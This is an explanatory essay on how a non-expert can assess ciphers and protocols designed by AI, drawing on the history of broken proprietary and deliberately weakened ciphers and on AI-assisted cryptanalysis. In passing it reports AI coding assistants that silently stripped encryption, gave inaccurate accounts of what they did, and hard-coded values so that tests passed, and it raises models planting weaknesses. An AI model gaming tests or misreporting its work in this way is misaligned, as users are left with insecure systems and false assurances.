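# Checking Security Designs Written by AI When the Requester Is Not an Expert

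## What the requester receives, and why a weakness in it does not show

Cryptography is the practice of protecting information against people who want to read, alter or forge it. It includes ciphers that scramble messages, procedures that let two computers agree on a secret key, and digital signatures that show who sent a message. For most of its history, specialists have designed these things and other specialists have tried to break them. Now a person with no training can ask an AI model for a new cipher or a secure messaging program and have something that looks finished the same afternoon. That person must then decide whether to use it without being able to judge it directly.

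Suppose a clinic manager asks a model for a new, secure way to send patient notes between the clinic's two sites. The manager receives a cipher, a protocol, a security proof and a program, which together are called the artifact. The program installs without trouble, and a note typed at one site appears at the other. The manager is the requester, the person who asks for a security design and must decide whether to use it.

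The clinic is hypothetical, but people already use AI this way. In May 2026 the security firm RedAccess told Axios it had found 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with AI coding tools. About 5,000 held sensitive corporate data, and OODA Loop's *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* lists medical records among the material on the open web.

### Four layers

The bottom layer is the cipher, a rule for turning a readable note into an unreadable one and back again using the same key. The key is a secret number that both sites hold. Cryptographers call a basic building block like the cipher a primitive.

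The protocol is the sequence of messages by which the two sites use the cipher. It determines how each site confirms the other's identity, how they agree on a shared key, and what happens when the same message arrives twice. A weak protocol is insecure even with a strong cipher. If nothing in a message marks it as new, someone can record Monday's instruction to double a dose and send it again on Thursday without decrypting it, and the receiving computer will accept it.

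The security proof is an argument that anyone who could break the protocol could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. It comes with an attacker model, which is a description of what the attacker can see, send, corrupt and compute. The proof usually assumes that the cipher is strong, so if the cipher is weak, every step can be valid without showing that the clinic's protocol is secure.

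The proof covers the protocol on paper, so it does not apply wherever the code that runs differs from that protocol. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier compared security to a chain in *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks* (1997), an essay in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's. One weak link is enough to break the chain, and that link is rarely the mathematics. Schneier's example was the browser company Netscape, whose security failed because of a bug in the part of the program that produced random numbers.

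A design also differs from its specification, its implementation and its deployment. Suppose the design, which is the idea itself, calls for a fresh secret key every day. The specification, which is the written statement of what the design or program must do, might require "a new 128-bit key each day" but omit that the key must be unpredictable. The implementation, which is the code, might then calculate the key from the date. This meets the specification, but anyone who has the program can calculate the key too. Even if somebody catches this, the key may still be exposed in the deployment, which is the program as it runs on real computers among real staff. For example, the key may sit in a shared folder that the cleaning contractor can open.

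A flaw similar to the calendar key has occurred in practice. For Privacy International's *Bad Vibes*, an experienced developer had AI coding assistants build several applications, including a server for Matrix, an open messaging standard. The assistant declared the server a complete implementation. But the server generated the same cryptographic identity at every start instead of storing one between runs, so every deployed copy would have presented identical keys.

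In the clinic's case the AI wrote the specification too, from a one-sentence request by someone who did not know what to ask for.

### Working and being secure

The manager's own tests will all succeed. Notes arrive intact, a look at a file in transit shows gibberish, and a wrong key produces an error. In symbols, the first of these results is

D(k, E(k, m)) = m

which means that encrypting a note m under the key k, and then decrypting the result under the same key, gives back m. The equation also holds for a "cipher" that does nothing and passes every note through untouched.

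At least one commercial product came close to that. RapidRemote worked as a program for controlling an office computer from home, and its makers advertised layers of sophisticated security. Schneier reported in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* (1998) that, with encryption switched on, the program applied a function that changes nothing, used no session key, and had a starting value so short that an eavesdropper had at most 256 possibilities to try.

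Seeing scrambled text in transit is not much better as evidence, because weak encryption produces it too. Privacy International's developer encountered a starker case with a Matrix messaging client. The first version sent everything unencrypted. When asked for encryption, the assistant invented its own scheme instead of using the one the standard requires. After further corrections, it began removing the encryption altogether without saying so. The application still sent and received messages, so a user who could not read the code would have noticed nothing.

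Schneier wrote in *Crypto-Gram* (1999) that "security has nothing to do with functionality", which sounds like an exaggeration until one looks at the form of the two claims. "The program delivers notes" is a claim about what happens in ordinary use, and ordinary use tests it. "The program is secure" is a claim about every attack that the attacker model allows:

- secure: for every allowed attack *a*, *a* fails;
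- insecure: there is some allowed attack *a* that succeeds.

A single successful attack proves that a design has a weakness, but a thousand failed attacks rule out only those thousand. Nobody can list the others, and any of them might still work.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, describes this in terms of sets. Let Y be the set of systems that will avoid bad outcomes. A breach shows that a system is outside Y, but a year without one does not show whether the system is in Y, because a breach may still come. For example, Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, mentions having used a six-letter password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Anyone can observe whether a system meets a written list of security goals, but the systems that meet those goals are a different set from Y. The clinic's system could meet every goal and still let an attacker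 take patients' notes in a way the list's author never thought of.

A proof does not close that gap, because, according to Herley, it must start from assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. If the assumption about what the attacker cannot do is wrong, a successful attack will expose the error, possibly too late for the clinic.

Herley was mainly criticizing security advice. If no observation can show that a system is secure, none can refute the claim that a given precaution is necessary, so precautions accumulate. Likewise, no experiment could establish that the clinic needs a standard cipher, so the case for one has to rest on track records.

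Failed attacks are still some evidence that a design is secure. Schneier wrote in a 1998 newsletter that the only way to prove an algorithm strong is years of analysis by the best cryptographers. That isn't proof by Herley's standard, and I think "prove" here is best read as "give good grounds for believing". Those grounds can also be undermined quickly. A paper on a form of fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on data without decrypting it, was submitted to a cryptography journal in May 2026 and appeared in August. Olejnik, who writes on privacy and technology policy, examined it that month with the help of AI, and the failure came to light the same day.

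A successful attack is also easy to confirm. Dunkelman, Ronen and Tramèr (2026), whose *CryptanalysisBench* uses 191 tasks to measure how well AI models find attacks on cryptographic designs, point out that a machine can verify a practical attack automatically. Even the clinic manager could check one by encrypting a note, giving the attacker only the encrypted version, and seeing whether the attacker can recover the note.

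### Schneier's law and Kerckhoffs's principle

Designers have long taken their own failure to break a cipher as a sign that it is strong. The English mathematician Charles Babbage admitted to this in an 1864 memoir, excerpted in MacTutor's *Charles Babbage and deciphering codes*. He wrote that everyone who knows a little about ciphers has a "strong conviction" that they can make one nobody else can read, and that cleverer people hold this conviction more firmly.

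Charles Babbage and Davies Gilbert, President of the Royal Society, each had a cipher he thought unbreakable. When they compared the two, they found they were the same, which made both men more confident in it. Many years later, while explaining the cipher to a friend, Babbage saw a possible way to break it. The friend gave him a test message, and Babbage read it within a couple of days, despite a mistake in the enciphering.

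The historian David Kahn later counted this belief among the false ideas that grip intelligent people most firmly. In 1998 Schneier wrote that anyone, amateur or expert, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break", and in 2004 the writer Cory Doctorow named this Schneier's law. In a later post, *Schneier's Law*, Schneier explained that people who make a cipher they cannot break mistakenly treat that as evidence that nobody can break it.

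Someone's failure to break a design is better evidence that the design is strong if that person would usually break a weak one. If a cryptographer who breaks nine in ten weak designs tries and fails, the odds that the design is strong go up tenfold, because a strong design always survives and a weak one survives only one time in ten. The clinic manager would fail against nearly every weak design, so the manager's failure barely changes the odds. This is why Schneier asks designers what they have broken.

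A chatbot can make people confident in their work without making them skilled at it. Boing Boing's *CIA Kryptos sculptor disgusted by flood of wrong AI solutions* (2025) reports that Jim Sanborn, the artist who made the Kryptos sculpture at CIA headquarters, complained of a surge of wrong solutions to its last unsolved panel from people who were "totally convinced" that AI had cracked it. They were trying to solve a cipher rather than design one, but their position was much like the manager's.

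*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) states that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published the principle in 1883, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put it as "the enemy knows the system". Cryptographers therefore reject the idea that a new cipher is safer because no attacker has seen it, which the manager may also suppose.

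The reason for the principle is that any secret may leak, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace. If a laptop goes missing, the clinic can change its keys that afternoon, but it could not invent, check and install a new cipher that quickly. Under the principle, the clinic may keep its design private, but the design must remain secure even if it is published.

### What key length measures

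If only the key is secret, an attacker can always try every key. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. The table shows how long it takes to try them all with one computer making a billion guesses a second, and with a million such computers. On average, the attacker finds the right key after trying half of them.

| Key length | Possible keys | One computer | A million computers |
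|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds | 4.3 microseconds |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes | 1.1 milliseconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years | 72 seconds |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years | 38 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²² years | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ years |

A short key is therefore one of the few faults that a requester can find with a calculator. A long key does not show that the cipher is secure, because the table covers only attackers who guess keys, and a flaw in the cipher may offer a shortcut that works however long the key is.

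The figures also hold only if every key is equally likely. Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* shows how wrong they can be when that isn't true. The security firm asked Claude Opus 4.6, since replaced by newer models, for a password in 50 separate conversations. Strength meters rated a typical 16-character result at about 100 bits. Irregular estimated about 27 bits, based on how unevenly the model chose each character. At a billion guesses a second, an attacker could try that many possibilities in roughly an eighth of a second. One password came up in 18 of the 50 conversations. For a 20-character password from GPT-5.2, the estimate was about 20 bits, where a random one would have had more than 120. Some coding agents called a proper random generator instead, but whether they did could depend on whether the request said "generate" or "suggest".

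### Mistaken, fitted or planted

The flaw in Irregular's passwords was an honest mistake, in that nobody wanted it and no test rewarded it. Such mistakes are common. *CIPHER* (2026), a benchmark for cryptographic code from language models, found vulnerability rates of 56 to 89 percent even when the prompt explicitly asked for secure code. It covers familiar flaws, such as reusing a starting value that should change or failing to check whether anyone has altered the message. Privacy International's health app also had a familiar flaw. It stored passwords without a salt, the random data that keeps two users with the same password from having identical records. A reviewer with a list of known errors will find many flaws of this kind.

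A design can also pass a check without serving its purpose. When Privacy International's developer asked for tests of the Matrix server, the assistant wrote the expected values into the program so that it would pass, and did not fix the broken parts. If the clinic manager asks for a cipher that passes a particular randomness test, the model may deliver one that does only that. This can happen without anyone intending harm. The requester can then learn little from the pass, because a test is informative about a design only if the design was not built around it. *CIPHER* similarly warns that developers could tune models to its own patterns without making their code more secure.

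A deliberate weakness is a flaw that someone planted in order to exploit it. The source might be a person who tampered with the model, the model's developer, or conceivably the model itself. Outside attackers can also introduce one without any intent on the model's part. Coding tools tend to invent the same nonexistent software packages repeatedly, and Lawfare describes how attackers can register those names and fill the packages with malware, which later AI-written programs include.

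Random testing is unlikely to find a planted flaw. Suppose the clinic's program misbehaves on one input in 2⁶⁴, and only the attacker knows which one. A tester who tried a billion random inputs a second for a year would have about one chance in six hundred of hitting it.

A design may not reveal whether a flaw in it was deliberate. When Schneier reviewed the documents of TriStrata, a company that sold an encryption system in the 1990s, he found passages that seemed written to deceive, but he thought ignorance was the more likely explanation. The assistant that removed the encryption from Privacy International's client also gave inaccurate accounts of what it was doing. It may have been confused, trying to make the errors go away, or doing something worse, and its messages would have been equally readable in each case.

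## Whether to accept a new design at all: the record of private and amateur ciphers

The clinic manager can decline the new cipher without being able to judge it. Other ciphers already do the same job, and the most widely used is the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES. The US government chose it in 2000 from fifteen candidates, after cryptographers around the world had spent about two years trying to break them, and cryptographers have kept trying to break AES since. AES is free, and nearly every phone and computer includes it. TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, can protect the connection between the two sites. So someone should ask why the clinic would want the AI's cipher before anyone examines it.

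*Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* (Schneier, 1999) describes a client with no training in cryptography who badly wanted his own encryption algorithm. Schneier's firm, Counterpane, broke the algorithm in a day. The client repaired it, and Counterpane broke it again in two days. Counterpane also broke the third version. The client was happy with the fourth, which survived 40 hours of analysis, all that the contract paid for.

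Schneier thought the client was worse off than before. Any competent cryptographer could have seen that the original design was bad, but the fourth version came with a written analysis, and another reviewer could probably spend a few days on it without finding a flaw. Each repair removed only the flaw Counterpane had found, so the flaws that remained tended to be ones that take more than 40 hours to find. With an AI model as both designer and reviewer, a requester could go through the same four rounds in a morning.

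Good designs also come about through breaking and repairing. Schneier's example was IPsec, a protocol for protecting internet traffic, which a committee designed in public while outsiders attacked its proposals. The client had far too little of this process, with only forty hours of one firm's time. By Schneier's account, hundreds of thousands of hours had gone into analyzing DES, the US standard before AES, and its stronger variant triple-DES.

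### Seven designs that millions of people used

Schneier's client was an amateur, and his cipher may never have been used. Large companies and standards bodies have had similar results with very widely used designs.

The electronics companies Matsushita and Toshiba developed the Content Scramble System (CSS), which protected films on DVDs from 1996. Only licensed manufacturers could see how it worked until 1999, when programmers extracted it from a software DVD player and the code appeared online. Within weeks, Frank Stevenson, who had not taken part in the extraction, published an attack that recovered a disc's key in under 18 seconds on a home computer.

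The cipher A5/1 encrypted calls on GSM mobile phones, which eventually numbered well over a billion. Engineers working on the European phone standard designed it in the late 1980s and kept it secret. Parts leaked in 1994, and researchers reconstructed the rest from a handset in 1999. A year later, Alex Biryukov, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described an attack that needed one long preparatory computation. Once that was done, a PC could find the key to a call in about a second, given the cipher's output for the first two minutes of the call.

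WEP was the original encryption for Wi-Fi. An engineering committee put it into the 1997 standard, which anyone could read, and by 2001 cryptographers had published serious attacks. Jovanovic and Neves cite a 2007 attack that recovered the secret key within minutes from intercepted traffic (*Practical Cryptanalysis of the Open Smart Grid Protocol*).

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless card for buses, trains and office doors. Its maker, the Philips chip business that became NXP, sold over a billion and kept the cipher, Crypto-1, secret for more than a decade. Researchers worked out the cipher by studying the chip's circuits and watching how cards and readers behaved. Radboud University disclosed the flaw in March 2008 (*Security Flaw in Mifare Classic*). Its researchers could recover a key within a second on ordinary hardware, and confirmed this on London's Oyster card and the Dutch transit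 card. A dispute over publication went to court. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, 2008) quotes the ruling that the damage came from "apparent deficiencies in cards" and notes that NXP did not appeal.

KeeLoq is a cipher used to unlock cars and garages. A South African company designed it in the 1980s and later sold it to the US chipmaker Microchip. Cryptographers could study it properly only after a confidential description appeared online in 2006. In *A Practical Attack on KeeLoq*, Indesteege, Keller and colleagues pointed out that its 64-bit key was short for something so widely used. Their team later built a device that collected the data for an attack in under 100 minutes. Finding the key then took 7.8 days on 64 processor cores. Another group measured the electricity that KeeLoq chips drew and could then copy a remote control within minutes.

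An industry association developed the Open Smart Grid Protocol for electricity meters. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, adopted it in 2012, and by 2015 over 4 million devices used it. The protocol combined an existing cipher, RC4, with a homemade method for detecting altered messages. Jovanovic and Neves worked from the written standard and did not test real meters. One of their attacks recovered the secret key using the protocol's responses to four messages chosen by the attacker and about 2²⁵ simple operations, which a PC finishes in well under a second. Because the encryption key was derived from the same secret, the attack broke the encryption too. The association added AES in July 2015, but according to The Register's *Zombie crypto stalks smart grids* (2016), grid operators then had to wait for vendors to support it.

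TETRA is a radio standard that police forces, railways and power companies use in more than 100 countries. ETSI issued it in 1995 and showed its ciphers only to parties that signed a confidentiality agreement. According to Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, this secrecy kept anyone from publishing an in-depth study for over twenty years. Three of the firm's researchers, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, then extracted the ciphers from a Motorola radio. They found that one cipher, TEA1, immediately compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits (*All cops are broadcasting*, 2023). A single graphics card tried every possible 32-bit key in 52 seconds.

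Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, told the journalist Kim Zetter that people who wanted high security should add measures such as end-to-end encryption. Meijer and colleagues had declined to vouch for that extra layer because its makers kept it secret too. In 2025 Midnight Blue published its analysis of one version of the layer. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that one of that version's settings runs AES with the key's strength cut from 128 bits to 56. Midnight Blue also demonstrated that ETSI's fix for another of the 2023 flaws did not work.

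| Design | In use or standardized from | Break published | Could outsiders read the design? | Cost of the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS (DVDs) | 1996 | 1999 | No | Under 18 seconds on a home computer |
| A5/1 (GSM phones) | 1991 | 2000 | No | About a second on a PC, after long preparation |
| WEP (Wi-Fi) | 1997 | 2001 | Yes | Minutes, by 2007 |
| MIFARE Classic (cards) | 1994 | 2008 | No | Within a second on ordinary hardware |
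| KeeLoq (car keys) | 1980s | 2008 | No | 100 minutes of collection, then 7.8 days on 64 cores |
| Open Smart Grid Protocol | 2012 | 2013–2015 | Yes | Four chosen messages and under a second |
| TETRA's TEA1 (radio) | 1995 | 2023 | No | 52 seconds on one graphics card |

Cryptographers broke the two readable designs within about four years. The five secret ones lasted between 3 and 28 years, with a median of about 14. Secrecy delayed public breaks, but all five designs eventually became known because manufacturers had to put the cipher into each player, phone, card or radio they sold. The delay also gave weak designs time to spread. Meijer and colleagues warn that replacing TEA1 means updating or exchanging every device on a network, with no secure transition period.

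A secret cipher could also be unsafe before anyone published a break. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had obtained TEA1 from an anonymous source and found the same weakness, but did not intend to publish it. Anyone who found it and meant to exploit it would also have kept quiet.

### Weakened on purpose

TEA1's designers meant it to be weak. Murgatroyd confirmed this in Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, saying that the cipher "wouldn't be exportable" with 80 bits of real strength, but he would not call the weakness a backdoor. An ETSI spokeswoman said that vendors knew of the reduction to 32 bits, but customers saw only the advertised 80. Murgatroyd also supposed that 32 bits had been enough 25 years earlier. Midnight Blue responded to such claims by running the attack on a laptop from 1998.

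The weakening is plain in the cipher itself, since one step has no purpose except to shrink the key. But hardly anyone outside the industry could see the cipher, and it takes an 80-bit key whether or not it uses all 80 bits. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) describes the one public hint, a leaked diplomatic cable from 2006 that put the encryption in TETRA equipment for export to Iran at "less than 40-bits".

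GEA-1's weakness was better hidden. The cipher encrypted GPRS, which gave many people their first mobile internet connection. ETSI's own group of cryptographers designed it in 1998, with six organizations contributing 429 person-days. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues got the cipher from an anonymous source and found, in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021), that its 64-bit key provided only 40 bits of security.

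GEA-1 uses the key to fill three registers, which are small stores of bits. Two of them hold 31 and 33 bits, so together they should have about 2⁶⁴ possible starting states, but they have only 2⁴⁰. Each register looks sound on its own, and the fault appears only when these two are examined together. With a table prepared in advance, Beierle and colleagues recovered the starting state in 25 minutes on a cluster of four server processors.

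To find out whether this could be an accident, they replaced the fixed constants that define the two registers with random ones a million times. The worst case lost 9 bits of strength, compared with 24 in GEA-1. In their counts, each additional bit of loss was about four times rarer than the one before. If that pattern continued, a loss of 24 bits would occur about five times in a quadrillion attempts. The group that designed GEA-1 later confirmed that the weakening was intentional, Knight reports in *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design*.

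Here too, an attentive outsider could have doubted that GEA-1 had 64-bit strength. ETSI's published report on the design process required the cipher to be "generally exportable", and French rules of 1998 relaxed some controls on ciphers whose keys an attacker could search in 2⁴⁰ tries. But nobody could have pointed to the flaw without seeing the cipher's design. ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but the Bochum researchers still had to ask manufacturers to remove it in 2021, according to CASA's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists*.

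Publication does not always settle the matter. Dual EC was a method for generating the random numbers from which programs make keys. It came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the US standards agency NIST published it in full in 2006, including two constants called P and Q. These are points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical curve on which cryptographers can add points together. Nobody explained how the designers had picked them. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever picked them could have arranged that

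P = dQ

for some secret number d, meaning that Q added to itself d times gives P. A person who knew d could look at a short stretch of the generator's output and predict everything that followed, including other people's keys. Calculating d from P and Q alone is infeasible. Outsiders could therefore prove that a trapdoor was possible, but not that anyone held the key to it. NIST withdrew the method in 2014, after press reports based on Edward Snowden's leaks that the NSA had planted a weakness. The next year the network company Juniper found unauthorized code in its firewalls, and researchers established that an intruder had replaced Q with another value.

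Cryptographers dislike unexplained constants because the designer was free to choose them, and the consequences of that choice may be visible only to the designer. Designers often limit this freedom by deriving constants from something familiar. The widely used hash function SHA-256 takes some of its constants from the cube roots of the first 64 prime numbers, and anyone can recalculate them. This does not rule out a deliberate weakness, because a dishonest designer can try many natural-looking rules and keep one that happens to give a weak result.

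An unexplained constant may also be harmless. People suspected the tables in DES for years, until cryptographers learned in the 1990s that the designers had chosen them to resist an attack the public did not yet know. TEA3, a TETRA cipher, also has an odd table. One cryptographer told Zetter that it reeked of a deliberate backdoor and predicted a published attack within a year. Gregor Leander of Bochum, one of the researchers who broke GEA-1, called the table very poorly done but could not see a way to exploit it.

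The clinic manager can ask the AI where each constant in its cipher came from. The AI will give some answer, but it is useful only if another person can follow the stated rule and get the same numbers. A cryptographer would still need to judge whether the numbers are any good.

### Warning signs in the sales material

Some bad products are easier to spot. Schneier published a list of nine warning signs in 1999 and later applied several of them to real companies in *Entries Tagged "doghouse"*, a collection of posts about dubious products.

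In 2019, Crown Sterling paid $115,000 for a sponsored talk at a security conference and advertised encryption based on "music's infinite variability" and artificial intelligence. Schneier found three of his warning signs there: pseudo-mathematical language, a claim to new mathematics, and general cluelessness. The company also said it could break a leading encryption method but would not publish the details, which fits his warning sign of unsubstantiated claims. He found no cryptographic credentials among the people involved.

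Crypteto boasted of a 49,152-bit key in 2009. An absurd key length is the easiest sign for a layperson to check, because modern ciphers of this type use 128 to 256 bits. Schneier calculated from the laws of thermodynamics that even a perfectly efficient computer running on the entire energy of an exploding star could count through only about 2²¹⁹ values. Extra bits beyond 256 therefore protect against nothing. (Public-key methods such as RSA work differently, and 2,048 bits is normal there.)

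The remaining signs on the 1999 list are proprietary cryptography, one-time pads, security proofs and cracking contests. A one-time pad is a theoretically perfect cipher that needs a random key as long as all the messages combined, so a product that claims to use one rarely does. Schneier included security proofs because some vendors advertise a proof of something other than what the buyer cares about.

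These signs are useful only when they are present, because a weak design may show none of them. Rejecting proprietary designs would have ruled out five of the seven in the table, but WEP and the Open Smart Grid Protocol were published standards with sober documentation. AI makes the other signs less useful. The people at Crypteto wrote nonsense because they did not know how cryptographers write, but a language model can describe a worthless cipher with a 256-bit key in correct terminology.

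### The ciphers nobody wrote papers about

The seven designs in the table do not show that most private ciphers are weak, because researchers pick targets that look promising and usually publish only when they succeed. Nobody knows how many private ciphers exist, so nobody can work out a failure rate.

TETRA also shows that a secret cipher need not be weak. Meijer and colleagues also extracted TEA2, the cipher for European emergency services, which was as secret as TEA1. They reported no comparable weakness in it, and recommended that TEA1's users switch. Because both ciphers were secret and both took an 80-bit key, buyers could not tell the good one from the bad one.

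The designers in the record were people, and many of them worked decades ago, constrained by slow chips and export rules. A current AI model has been trained on the published attacks on their work and may well avoid mistakes like those in the smart grid protocol. None of these cases measures how good a model's ciphers are. *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography* (Schneier, 2015) attributes the smart grid failure to amateurs, and anyone who accepts that explanation could reasonably expect a better designer to do better.

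But amateurism explains only part of the record. Specialists designed GEA-1, and Murgatroyd described the group behind TETRA's ciphers as "all cryptographers". A more consistent pattern is that each design was in millions of devices before independent cryptographers had attacked it in public. Usually this was because the design was secret, but outsiders were free to examine WEP and the smart grid protocol and did so only after products were in use. An AI's new cipher has likewise had no outside attempts to break it when the model delivers it, however capable the model is.

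The case against accepting the cipher also holds even if failures are rare. If nineteen out of twenty ciphers from some model were sound, the manager would still be taking a one-in-twenty chance of exposing every patient's notes, and would gain nothing that AES does not already provide. Schneier remarked in 1999 that new algorithms are generally no faster, smaller or more efficient than existing ones.

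If someone breaks the clinic's private cipher, the clinic may never find out. One argument for using a private cipher anyway is that attackers concentrate on popular ones, and a break in AES would hit everybody at once. But everybody would also hear about that break, and suppliers would rush out replacements.

### What "standard" has to mean

Official standards bodies approved TETRA, GEA-1, WEP, the smart grid protocol and Dual EC, so a requester who asks only whether a design is a standard would have accepted all five. The evidence in favor of AES is that its design is public and that many capable people with no stake in it, some of whom now use AI, have attacked it for over twenty-five years.

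A design can also be insecure even if it uses a good cipher. The weakened TETRA setting used AES, and a buyer who asked would have been told so. The smart grid protocol and WEP were both built around RC4, which was popular and respected when WEP's designers chose it. Both protocols used RC4 in ways that made them less secure. If the clinic's AI invents a protocol that uses AES, the protocol is still a new design. AI-written code can also misuse AES and TLS. If the manager chooses them, the manager no longer has to judge a cipher and a protocol, but someone with expertise must still confirm that the program uses both as their designers intended.

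Even good standards can become insecure over time. In 1999 Schneier cited DES, which had a 56-bit key, as a thoroughly analyzed design. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had built a machine for about $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Analysts had found no practical attack better than trying keys, but computers had become fast enough to try them all.

There are other good reasons to design a new cipher. The chips in transit cards and sensors may be too small to run AES well, so NIST held a public competition for lighter designs and published the resulting standard in 2025. A large quantum computer would break today's main public-key methods, so cryptographers have spent years working on replacements. Fully homomorphic encryption also needed new designs, because ordinary ciphers don't allow computation on data while it is encrypted.

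A new cipher can be weak even when there is a real need for it. ETSI announced new TETRA ciphers in 2022, citing the threat from quantum computers, and at first kept them secret like the old ones. After the Midnight Blue disclosures, ETSI (2023) announced that it would publish both the old and new ciphers so that researchers could examine them. According to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, TEA7, the new counterpart of TEA1, has an effective key of 56 bits, the same as DES. Unlike the original buyers of TEA1 radios, buyers can look this up before ordering.

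In all these cases somebody could name a requirement that the existing designs did not meet. Sending notes between two offices is what AES and TLS are for. If the AI insists that the clinic is an exception, the manager can ask it which requirement the standard designs do not meet and take the answer to an expert, who can assess it far more quickly than a new cipher.

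## Having the design attacked, by people and by AI

An expert may agree that the clinic needs something the standard designs do not offer, or the manager may want to know how good the AI's cipher is before giving it up. Either way, somebody has to try to break the cipher. One successful attack is enough to reject it. If nobody breaks it, how much that counts in its favor depends on who tried, how long they spent and what they already knew.

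### What a competition adds

NIST's public competitions are some of the hardest tests for new designs. Designers submit a full description and a working program, NIST publishes both, and anyone may attack any entry. After each round NIST drops some entries, so attackers can spend more time on the rest. The competition that chose AES set the pattern for later ones on hash functions (which reduce a file of any size to a short fingerprint), ciphers for very small chips, and public-key methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

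Nobody knows what share of private ciphers fail, but competitions keep a list of their entries. Dunkelman and colleagues took 183 of their benchmark tasks from these four competitions, using nearly all the entries that didn't win. By their classification, 51 of the 183, more than a quarter, have a known practical attack, even though the designers knew that rivals would look for mistakes. Only two of the 51, SIKE and Rainbow, had reached the late rounds, along with 27 others that nobody has broken in practice. The clinic's cipher is at the stage all 183 were at when they were submitted, before rivals had examined them.

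Attackers rarely break a good cipher outright, so they work on weakened versions. Many ciphers repeat one scrambling operation, called a round, and can be weakened by removing rounds. AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds. The best known attack on five rounds takes about 2¹⁶ steps, or a fraction of a millisecond at a billion steps a second. The best known attack on six rounds takes about 2⁴⁰ steps, or 18 minutes, and the best on seven takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or 40 trillion years.

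A cipher's security margin is the number of its rounds that no useful attack reaches. AES has a margin of 3 rounds out of 10, and ChaCha, another widely used cipher, has 13 out of 20. Present-80, a cipher for small devices, has 2 out of 31, although the attack on the other 29 is only about twice as fast as trying every key. These figures are informative because skilled people have tried to break as many rounds as they could. If the AI tells the manager that its cipher has 20 rounds, the manager learns nothing about the margin, because nobody has tried to break even 5 of them.

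A serious flaw can stay hidden through years of such work, as one did in SIKE. SIKE was a way for two computers to agree on a secret key, and it was meant to be secure against quantum computers. Its designers submitted it to NIST in 2017, and NIST moved it into the fourth round of its evaluation in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that broke it completely. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the break took an hour on a laptop.

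The attack on SIKE relied on a 1997 theorem that had been available throughout the review. Five years of failed attacks had shown that the methods cryptographers thought to try did not work. This was a good reason to prefer SIKE to an entry nobody had examined, but it did not rule out an attack by a method nobody had considered.

### HAWK

HAWK was a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It entered a further NIST process that opened with a 2022 call for proposals, and remained a candidate through two rounds of expert review over two years. In May 2026, NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* listed it among the nine schemes advancing. In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found.

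HAWK's public key describes a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. This is a simple grid in disguise, and anyone who can undo the disguise can forge signatures. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed that a forger who knew one extra symmetry of the grid, beyond the obvious ones, would have to solve a problem only half the size. They had no way to find such a symmetry, and wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security. Mythos Preview found a way to compute such a symmetry from the public key.

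The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model use. Several copies of the model read papers, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the decisive idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management.

For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected amount of computation needed to find a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers had published that version as a target for attackers and did not propose it for real use. The two larger versions are still far from feasible to attack. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate that the computation needed fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for one and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for the other.

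NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, a page last updated in October, confirms that the submission team withdrew HAWK. However, Anthropic's account and the abstract that Straznickas and Weis posted in August both describe it as a candidate still under consideration. On 29 July, The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK was still on NIST's list, then added an update the same day saying that HAWK's team had confirmed the attack and withdrawn the scheme.

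HAWK's team withdrew it; NIST did not reject it, and nobody has forged a signature with the versions meant for use. The team could have restored the lost strength by doubling the key size, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and the larger version could not compete. The team withdrew HAWK within about a day of the attack's publication, but the decision looks less hasty because Anthropic had shown them the attack in June.

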